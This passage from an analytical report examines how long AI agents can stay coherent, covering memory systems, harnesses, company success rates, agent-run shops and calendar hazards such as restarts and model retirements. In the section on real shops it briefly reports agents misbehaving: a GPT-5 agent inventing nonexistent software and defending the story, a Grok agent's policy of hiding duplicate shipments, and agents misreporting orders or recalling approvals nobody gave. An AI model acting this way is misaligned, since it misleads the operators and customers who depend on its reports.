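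Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025) at Google had earlier divided the work in a similar way in *COMPASS*. A main agent does the research, an overseer watches for loops and signs that the answer is ready, and a context manager writes a fresh brief whenever the overseer steps in. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.8% with search tools alone and 35.4% with COMPASS.

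Most of that gain did not require several agents. A single Gemini agent with tools for reflecting on its progress and tidying its context reached 29.8%, while the best rival multi-agent system reached 31.8%. Single agents tended to persist with plans that had already failed, perhaps because newer text had buried the evidence against them. The separate overseer seems to help with that, but it accounts for less than a third of the improvement.

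### How much of the limit belongs to the harness

On ARC-AGI-3, the same model can score very differently depending on the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. The higher figure matters more for judging how long a capped agent could keep working, because an operator will use the best harness available. The gap suggests that part of the model's apparent weakness came from the software around it. It is unclear how much of the gap came from memory, since the two harnesses may differ in other ways.

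The scoring squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human standard would score 62.7%. That score therefore doesn't mean that the agent failed 37% of the levels. Better memory can raise such a score simply by saving the agent from repeating experiments.

Harness designers can also put their own skill into the software. Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG, which has a prompt of about 30 lines, with a harness whose 600-line prompt told the agent to build and update a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5, the simulator harness scored 45.1% and PRO-LONG scored 41.2%, but the simulator harness used 5.8 times as many tokens. An operator with a fixed amount of computation per second might therefore prefer PRO-LONG. Two of the models in the study came out after the games were public and might have seen them in training, so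 the differences between harnesses are more reliable than the scores.

### The dispute over learning on the job

People get better at a job over a year, but a model with fixed weights has the same abilities on its thousandth day as on its first, plus whatever its notes contain. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He compared training such a model for a job to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He also described a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement after a compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it.

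Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, made related points on Patel's podcast later that year. Karpathy said agents still lacked continual learning, among other abilities. Sutskever described a powerful future system as an eager learner that would pick up each job by doing it, as people do, rather than a finished expert in everything.

The opposing view is that an agent can learn without changing its weights if it keeps good enough records. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds research moving in this direction. Agents now store memories that last across tasks, build libraries of reusable skills, and revise their own working rules after feedback. The survey counts all of these as continual learning, alongside weight updates.

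Fox and colleagues' tests on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the game for good, provide some evidence for this view. Their agents played the same dungeon five times in a row, and PRO-LONG kept its log between games. The score estimates a human player's chance of winning from the point the agent reached. The log made little difference in the first game. Over five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and the open model Kimi K3's averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. The models learned something from earlier games without any change to their weights, but they were still far from winning reliably and had replayed only one dungeon.

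Results on updating weights during use are mixed. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compared repeated compaction with "consolidation", in which a system extracts facts from past conversations and trains the model on them. After three rounds, the model kept 94.3% of general knowledge with consolidation and 62.0% with compaction. For particular events, the figures were 78.2% and 31.5%. Corrections to procedures, such as which function to call after an error, survived compaction 36.3% of the time.

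Those results show that training beats summaries of summaries, which are a weak baseline. They don't show that it beats a searchable record, and recall from an archive was about 95% in the twelve-fact experiment. Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights for a new task damages what the model could do before. Hou, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which repeated training eroded general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and even safety behaviour. Some of the damage was recoverable, and methods in which a model learns from its own outputs seem to cause less of it.

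Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an approach between the two in *ActiveMem*. Their system stores experience as a tree, with broad subtasks in the upper branches and details in the lower ones. At each step it follows the branch that best matches the situation and turns it into a short numerical signal added to the model's input. The model's weights stay fixed, but a small separate network learns through trial and error what to store and how to use it.

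On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a three-billion-parameter model completed 19% of tasks unaided. Three systems that retrieved written notes from past experience raised this to between 33% and 41%, reinforcement learning on the model's weights raised it to 55%, and ActiveMem raised it to 73%. So for small models, written notes helped less than reinforcement learning, and a trained memory helped more than either. The same model rose from 36% to 92% on a programming benchmark, a jump so large that the results need independent replication. The largest model in the study had eight billion parameters, and stronger models may make much better use of written notes.

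An agent that doesn't learn on the job can still work at a constant rate r, so its total work, r × t, keeps growing with time t. It falls behind a person who improves every year and may never manage the hardest parts of a job, but a coherence ceiling would be a different kind of limit because it would stop total work from growing. Learning would make r grow over time, so a speed-capped agent that learned on the job would do more total work than one with a constant r.

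### What memory can and cannot restore

Stored text works best for facts, decisions and progress, provided that the agent saves enough to check them later. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with arithmetic. An agent that saves the individual items on a bill can recalculate the total after learning that it used the wrong formula, but an agent that saves only the total can't. Similarly, an agent that notes "use the older library" without the reason can't tell when to stop using it. A note that was correct when written can also be out of date by the time the agent reads it.

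Some skills can be written down too, often best as a program. The maze simulator was in effect a skill that the agent had learned and saved, and it could be reused exactly, unlike advice in prose. Skills that nobody can reduce to a procedure are harder to save. A fuller record of past bargains would not fix the weak bargaining that cost some of the simulated shops so much money, unless the model could work out from the record what it should have done.

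Memory systems seem least likely to improve an agent's judgment, because the model that reads the notes has the same weaknesses as the one that wrote them. They may make the agent more consistent without improving its decisions, as with Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Knowing what to look up lies somewhere in between. The reminders at Meta and the overseer in COMPASS show that another model can supply part of this knowledge, and PRO-LONG shows that a model that programs well can search a huge record by itself. The stronger working model gained less from Meta's reminders than the weaker one, which suggests that newer models need less of this help. But in all these tests, the agent or the model watching it had some clue that it should look. A slow agent could work for months before an early detail became relevant again, and none of the experiments lasted long enough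 to show whether the agent would think to search for that detail.

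## Records of agents doing real work

Companies now use agents in their daily work, and a few agents have run real shops or public projects for months. Records of this work include conditions that the experiments leave out, such as vague instructions, helpers who answer late and customers who try to trick the agent. But the records are harder to interpret because they don't show how the same company would have done without agents.

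### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well coding agents did the tasks its researchers gave them between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by their estimated length in human-equivalent hours and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

Leaving out tasks the classifier can't judge could bias the success rates in either direction. Suppose it can't judge 20 of 100 tasks and counts 37 of the other 80 as successes. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

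People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In a November update, OpenAI instead estimated the share of tasks that agents finished on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it reached the 35% already mentioned.

The rate varied widely by type of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update.

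| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run can go on for a long time, but each check is a small job with a fairly clear answer. Agents did much worse at writing code that other systems depend on. Even work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

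Despite these failure rates, the agents were doing a great deal of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October the agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours, or almost two agents working around the clock for each researcher. The median researcher used $2,400 of computation a day at list prices, twice what a skilled person costs for eight hours at $150 an hour.

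An organisation can get a large total amount of work from agents that fail most tasks longer than half a working day, provided it has enough people to assign the tasks and recognise the failures. A rate cap would reduce what each agent does in a day, but work would still accumulate in this way.

Google has published less. It announced the general release of its model Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), with a chart of success by task length much like OpenAI's. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

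### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks these company records show that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He bases this on his estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The rule of thumb that predicts horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario by the AI Futures Project was off by a factor of more than 100.

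He blames the tidiness of benchmark tasks and says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Some tasks may be impossible for any agent, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. If u is the share of such tasks, METR's type of curve becomes

P(L) = (1 − u) / (1 + (L/T50)^β)

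where T50 and β describe only the tasks that can be done. The table fits this curve to OpenAI's two success rates in each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups of tasks. The values of u are assumptions.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
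| 10% | 60 minutes | 3.0 hours | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | 4.1 hours | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

In the top row, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months while the 80% horizon barely moves. The slow growth at 80% fits Naam's claim, but a constant share of impossible tasks could also cause it, because such tasks hold down the 80% horizon most. If one task in five is impossible, the 80% horizon more than doubles in seven months. These horizons are only a rough guide because they are far shorter than the tasks the curve was fitted to.

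Naam's claim about the level holds up better, since even 44 minutes is far less than nine hours. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he reports that other adjustments would not change his conclusions much.

Who is timed makes a bigger difference. An expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experts, a task it lists as 16 minutes could take the people METR timed up to 160 minutes, which would cut the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam accepts the tenfold difference but points out that it doesn't close the gap.

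OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. As researchers see agents improve, they will probably give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. But they also hold back work they expect agents to fail at. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work than in the published results.

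A low 80% horizon also matters less to someone who can spot a failed attempt quickly and try again. Infobae describes a survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model. The researchers still complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review. Naam's figures are good evidence against leaving agents alone with important work for days, but weaker evidence about how much work they do under supervision.

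### Who kept the plan at Anthropic

METR's November study of Anthropic examined the pace of research rather than success on single tasks, and found progress running 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express, it concluded that people remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI models as assistants. But it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

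According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Infobae explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured tasks entirely on its own.

In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez recounts how one Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions because people could try ten ideas with Claude and see which ones worked. Here the agents make many short attempts while a person remembers why the project exists and decides what to try next, so no agent has to hold a plan for months. If this is how AI speeds up research, weak long-run coherence limits agents' total work less than it would if they worked alone.

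The people did become a limit in another way. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet progress overall was only 1.9 times as fast. If a share s of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the overall speed-up would be

1 / (1 − s + s/12)

which equals 1.9 when s is about 0.52. So the two figures would fit together if about half the work sped up twelvefold and the other half not at all. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity, so the 12 could well be too high.

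Critics have also questioned the 1.9 figure. Ord suggests that the jump in test scores came partly from one unusually large training run, and that without it progress was about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tested METR's result on public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced.

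METR's result also comes from tasks that are easy to grade. Nobody knows whether messier work, which makes up much of any project lasting years, has sped up as much.

### Large programs that agents built

Some published projects are much longer than any task behind the company success rates. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, reported using agents to port 535,496 lines of its code in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. He was the only engineer, and the agents worked in about 50 workflows.

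This project would take a programmer nearly 11 years at 200 checked lines a day, or about two years at 1,000. A single system capped at human speed and running nonstop would need 2.4 years at the slower rate and about six months at the faster one. So a strict cap could turn a project of days into one of months or years, but the project didn't require one agent to stay coherent for all that time.

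A port is also unusually well suited to agents. The old program defines what the new one should do, down to small details, whereas a new product has no such reference. Engineers can translate one part without understanding the whole, so the work divides easily, and they can find errors by running both programs and comparing the results.

Google's Argon agents are similarly helping to move large programs from C and C++ to Rust, some of them more than 800,000 lines long, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. "Helping" could mean anything from writing most of the code to suggesting small changes. Google also hasn't said how many engineers take part, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the agents did.

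A project that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in February 2026 comes closer to building something from scratch. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for about two weeks to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000 to produce, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

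The agents needed almost 2,000 sessions, so on average each session added only about 50 lines to the final program. No session could remember the whole project, so each agent read the shared code and notes, claimed a job by writing a file that the others could see, and ran the tests. Carlini wrote little or none of the compiler, but he decided what would count as correct and put much of his effort into the tests. He also used an established compiler to find out which part of a large program the new compiler was getting wrong.

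Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, a pattern Deng and colleagues measured in SWE-Milestone. Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Anthropic has also said that Claude worked for more than 30 hours without help on an application similar to the chat service Slack, as Rodriguez notes. That would be a single long run, but the claim comes from the company that sells the model.

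All these accounts come from people who had a success to report. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to leading technical work favour successes, and that those contributions are hard to weigh against human effort. If ten teams attempt a port and only the best one writes about it, readers learn that the port is possible but not how often attempts succeed. For a rate cap, the possibility alone matters, because operators who can recognise a good result can try again.

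### Real shops

Agents have run real vending machines as well as the simulated ones in Vending-Bench. By August 2025 Andon Labs had placed seven agent-run machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents, which ran on six models, sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). They chose the goods, prices and suppliers, and talked with customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff stocked the machines for a fee.

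None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. They handled small tasks well but planned poorly over longer periods and gave in to customers. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of future credit for $1 during a "happy hour". A customer then bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him use some of that credit to pay for the purchase. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

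The agent didn't work out that the happy-hour orders would cost about $493,345 and had brought in $40 until someone asked whether the offer made financial sense. It then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found more generally that agents got back on track when someone, sometimes a well-meaning customer, reminded them of their goal or asked whether a plan was feasible.

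The agents had a harder time than those in the simulation because people in these offices tried to fool them, usually several times a day at each machine. Their failures also differed from the breakdowns in 2025's simulated shops. An agent that sells a car for a dollar still keeps track of its business, since it remembers the order and records it correctly, but it has replaced the goal of making money with pleasing the customer. It returns to the original goal when somebody mentions it.

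Memory problems caused some of the false statements. Agents misreported the status of orders when the right information had left the context window or when they failed to look it up, and most apologised and corrected themselves once someone objected. In other cases, agents invented things. One running on GPT-5 described nonexistent software for filling Amazon shopping carts and defended the story under repeated questioning.

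One failure got worse the longer the agents ran. In an office where a "CEO" agent directed two others, the agents' language became increasingly dramatic as they read their own and each other's messages. When staff took more than half an hour to handle some refunds, the CEO wrote of a "nuclear payment crisis" and filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, such agents stopped using their tools effectively.

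The agent's own messages, rather than the wait itself, caused the failure, and it wrote them because the harness kept calling the model while there was nothing to do. In half an hour, an agent that takes a step every ten seconds has 180 chances to make things worse, and one running at a tenth of that speed has 18. In this kind of failure, a slow agent should run for more hours before failing than a fast one, unless the harness pauses both until the answer arrives.

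The same office also showed some stability. Its three agents worked together for months, and neither worker tried to overrule the CEO or get around its decisions.

### From Project Vend to AI Village

In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs. The project shows the effect of changing the harness as well as the model. In the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and finished with less money than it started with. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer and red tie, then attributed this to an April Fool's joke and returned to normal.

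In the later phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shop better tools for tracking stock and customers, added an agent as chief executive, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. The chief executive contributed little, and a large part of the improvement came from making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before it promised anything. The harness can supply such a checklist at every step, however long the shop runs. Staff still did the physical work, and because the models also changed, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the procedures.

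AI Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat, and anyone can watch. In the first project, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity over roughly a month, and viewers could write to them. The agents ran for only a few hours a day, so the experiment's total running time is much shorter than its calendar length, and the goals and models changed often. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether one agent could pursue one goal for a year.

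Long public records like these rarely measure how much humans helped. Viewers gave advice in AI Village, and Andon Labs' customers reminded agents to make a profit. Staff at Andon Labs also stopped an agent's email to MIT offering to license research algorithms for a vending business. Each of these acts may have prevented a failure, but sales totals don't record them.

OpenAI comes closest to measuring this, because it reports how often successful tasks involved human intervention. But a one-line answer to a question and an afternoon spent repairing the agent's code both count as intervention. Estimating how much agent work one person could supervise under a rate cap would require the hours of human help per hour of agent work, which none of these records includes.

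## What calendar time does to a slow agent

A rate cap reduces an agent's work per attempt through m, the rate of fatal failures that come with the passing of time. Benchmark runs last only hours, so they provide little evidence about m. Better evidence comes from the software that companies sell to keep agents running for weeks, and from AI companies' notices of changes to their own services.

### How an agent lasts for months

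Cloudflare (a network and cloud-computing company), Google and Anthropic all publish instructions for building agents that last for weeks or longer. Each company is describing its own products, so these accounts are better evidence of the systems' design than of their performance.

In all three designs the agent runs only now and then. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes an agent as a permanent name with a stored state. After about two minutes without activity, the platform removes the agent from memory, which Cloudflare calls hibernation. The agent then uses no computing power until an email, a timer or a message from another program wakes it. Its saved state and schedule survive, but anything it held only in memory is lost. Of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, about 100 need computing power at any moment.

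Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) calls each waking period a run. An event arrives, the agent does the task, saves notes about what happened and goes back to sleep. If outside programs called the agent directly, a crash could lose an event, so they write events to a permanent list, and a worker program passes them to the agent.

The third element is durable execution, which *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) explains for readers in business software. The system records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning but reuses the recorded results of completed steps, so it quickly returns to where it stopped. These results can be out of date. A program that restarts on Friday will still use a price the agent looked up on Monday.

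According to Cloudflare's *Durable execution*, code updates and system restarts remove an agent from memory once or twice a day, cutting any open connection. A run that hasn't saved its steps then has to start over, as failed runs did in the older system described in *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem*, an account by the email-security company Abnormal AI of its own agents. If restarts come at random, once a day on average, a run that needs 14 uninterrupted days succeeds about once in 1.2 million attempts. Even a fast agent therefore needs to save its steps on a long job, so that a restart loses only about half a step of work.

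Fixed time limits cause more trouble for slow agents than for fast ones. Cloudflare stops scheduled tasks after 15 minutes. A check that takes two minutes at full speed would take 26 minutes for an agent 13 times slower, so a developer would have to split it into parts.

### Facts that change and replies that never arrive

Probably the most frequent hazard is that a fact changes after the agent has checked it. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, assume that a fact changes at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still holds a time τ after the last check is then

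e^(−λτ)

A fact that changes once a year on average has a 96% chance of still holding after two weeks and a 61% chance after six months. If a plan depends on ten such facts, the chance that all ten still hold is 68% after two weeks and 0.7% after six months.

Checking again just before acting removes most of this difference, though not for facts that change quickly. Suppose 100 steps separate the check from the action. An agent with ten-second steps takes 17 minutes to complete them, and one 13 times slower takes 3.6 hours. A hotel price that changes once a day on average will have changed by the time the agent acts in 1% of cases for the fast agent and 14% for the slow one.

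Merimi and colleagues also tested how well models revise earlier decisions. In one invented case, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30, and at 18:40 a grid operator announces a power cut there. Later news made 48 of 75 such decisions wrong. Models that received no news were right 36% of the time, exactly the share of decisions that should have stood. When a program compared each news item with the stored decisions and passed the best matches to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 97% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 99%.

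A harder set included news that named only something further up the chain, such as the substation supplying the restaurant's district. Claude scored 91% after writing down, as it made each decision, which events would upset that decision. Two weaker models given the same notes scored 64% and 62%, compared with 50% without any news. The matching needs no calls to the language model, so a rate cap would hardly slow it.

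Outside such a system, an agent often has to decide for itself when to check again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an assistant should repeat a lookup after a given delay, and compared their answers with models' behavior. The models did about as well as guessing (50%) without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. These were 2025 models, and training aimed at the problem looked promising.

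Old information can also mislead an agent that has the new information. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory systems that returned the same top search result for every question, but one also supplied outdated versions. When the text showed no dates, these outdated versions lowered the accuracy of the answers by 29.5 percentage points in one comparison and 65.6 in another.

The agent may also never learn how an action turned out. Prakash describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It waits two days for a manager to approve the price and three weeks for the goods, and in that time the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer. A restart can cut the connection after an order has reached the supplier but before the confirmation comes back.

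The number of lost confirmations depends more on how many requests the agent makes than on how long the job takes. If each request stays open for two seconds and restarts come 1.5 times a day, about one reply is lost for every three jobs of 10,000 requests. A rate cap does not change this, because the supplier's computer takes two seconds to reply either way.

### Approvals that nobody gave

Google developers Saboo and Dong (2026) write in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* that when an agent pauses for three days to wait for a signature and then resumes with its whole history in the context window, it frequently "remembers" approvals that nobody gave or skips steps it assumes are complete. They give no figures, and they offer the observation as a reason to use Google's toolkit.

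The model works only from the text it receives, so the three days can't have affected it directly. More likely, the history has a gap where the wait was, and the model fills it with what usually comes next. An uncapped agent waiting for the same signature would have the same gap in its history.

Google's tutorial, which builds an agent to help new employees through their first weeks, addresses this by storing the current stage of the work outside the conversation. There are six named stages, from "start" to "completed". The harness puts the current stage into the instructions at every call, and only the tools can change it. The model can still write that an employee has signed, but this doesn't change the stored stage.

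### Services that change underneath the agent

Agents also depend on services that other companies run. A November 2026 copy of OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns gives 30 November as the end date for its Agent Builder tool and stored reusable prompts, after 180 days' notice. By 26 October, affected companies could no longer create custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for one purpose), according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Changes by the operator can do similar damage. A routine update to one team's server wiped tools that an agent had spent a whole session installing, and the agent reinstalled everything while reporting progress throughout.

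Access can lapse when nobody uses it. OpenAI says that since July 2026, organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs (extra training of a model for one customer). Passwords and access tokens also expire, but companies rarely publish how often this stops an agent. According to AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime*, Anthropic's hosted agents keep their tokens in a vault outside the workspace, so the system can replace a failed workspace without losing access.

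The developer can also retire the model itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, claiming better multi-step work (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains*, 2026). On 14 October, less than six months later, it retired the model from ChatGPT and from Codex for subscribers. Jin (2026) had reported the plan about four weeks earlier, on 17 September, in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*. Before OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex in August, subscribers had to update custom agents and scheduled tasks, according to *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes.

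Developers who pay per use through OpenAI's programming interface (API) keep access to models much longer. They could still use GPT-5.5 after October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in the API in December 2026, after about 16 months.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. An operator who starts a six-month job on a generally available model with no announced retirement date should therefore finish before the model is retired.

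Finally, the owner's plans or budget can change. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI announced a smaller usage allowance for its $200-a-month plan on 29 September and cancelled the cut a month later. On the day it announced the cut, it also introduced "dots", always-on agents that were free for a month, with later terms still to be announced. A new owner or manager could also drop a project. The non-profit behind AI Village often changed its agents' goals, but there seem to be no published cases of an agent losing its job through a change of ownership.

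### The same job in two weeks and in six months

Suppose a job takes 4,368 human-equivalent hours, a little over two work-years. An agent at 13 times human speed that starts on 1 May 2026 finishes on 15 May. An agent capped at human speed finishes on 30 October. The table counts what each agent would have encountered if it had relied on all the services mentioned. The ten facts and the 90-day passwords are assumptions.

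| Event | Two-week agent | Six-month agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts, at one or two a day | 14 to 28 | 182 to 364 |
| Changes in ten facts that each change once a year on average | 0.4 | 5 |
| Passwords expiring after 90 days | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 leaving ChatGPT and Codex | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI restricting fine-tuning (7 May and 2 July) | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI ending the creation of custom GPTs for some companies | 0 | 1 |
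| OpenAI announcing a smaller allowance | 0 | 1 |

Restarts are by far the most frequent event, but they do almost no harm because completed steps are saved. If a step takes 130 seconds, the slow agent loses less than seven hours to 364 restarts in six months. Apart from restarts, the slow agent encounters about 12 events and the fast one between one and two.

How much this matters depends on what share of the events end the run for good. If one in ten does, the fast agent gets through the job without a fatal calendar failure 87% of the time and the slow one 30% of the time. If one in a hundred does, the figures are 99% and 89%. Nobody seems to have measured this share. Most of the events come with a notice or an error message that an operator can act on, so one in ten looks high for a supervised agent. An unsupervised agent could do worse.

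At one in ten, m would be about one fatal failure per 3,600 calendar hours, compared with the one per 1,000 assumed earlier for illustration. An agent that works at a tenth of human speed and makes one fatal error per 200 hours of work would then average 129 hours of work per attempt instead of 67. Without calendar failures, it would average 200.

The example also assumes that the agent never has to wait for anyone. If a job requires w hours of work at speed r and W hours of waiting for other people, it lasts

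T = W + w/r

and the cap lengthens only the second term. With 12 weeks of waiting added, the fast agent needs 14 weeks and the slow one 38, so the slow agent is exposed to calendar hazards for 2.7 times as long, not 13 times. Google's onboarding job consists almost entirely of waiting. If it needs 20 minutes of the model's time at full speed, an agent 13 times slower takes four hours longer over two weeks, and both agents meet practically the same hazards.

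### What waiting costs, and who takes over

An agent in hibernation uses no computation, and it doesn't get tired or look for another job. Anthropic charges eight cents per hour of running time for a hosted session, on top of the model's usual price. Even a session that ran continuously for six months would cost only about $350 in these fees, far less than paying a person to wait that long for a delivery.

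Better models are also released while a slow agent works. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. If prices reflected only computation, an agent that switched models halfway through a job could do about 4.5 times as much work from then on under the same cap. But prices also reflect competition and profit, and the saving on typical work was 40%.

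A new model can usually take over from the old one. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). Those conversations would have needed a third model by mid-October.

The successor has to read the record, which takes time under a strict cap. At seven tokens a second, reading a million tokens takes about 40 hours, or about 1% of a six-month job, if reading a token needs as much computation as writing one. Only the written record carries over. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they came from, so an agent that had learned its job through extra training would lose what it had learned.

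A harness built for one model may also work poorly with the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the window periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare the results before switching, and its notice periods leave time for that. An operator who holds a copy of an openly published model can avoid forced retirement.

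People have long managed projects that outlast any one worker. NASA was still operating its Voyager probes more than 45 years after launching them in 1977. If 15% of an organisation's staff leave each year, only about a fifth of the original team remains after ten years. An agent whose model is replaced every 16 months would go through about seven handovers in the same time.

Human handovers are easier in one respect, because staff leave one by one and those who stay can tell newcomers what nobody wrote down, whereas a retired model is withdrawn everywhere on the same day. Organisations still lose knowledge, as the studies of wartime shipyards and aircraft factories found. But unlike any new employee, a model's successor can search a complete log of what its predecessor did.

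Some long projects end because their owners lose interest or run out of money, and good records do not prevent that. If an agent needs six months instead of two weeks, its owner has 13 times as long to cancel the job.
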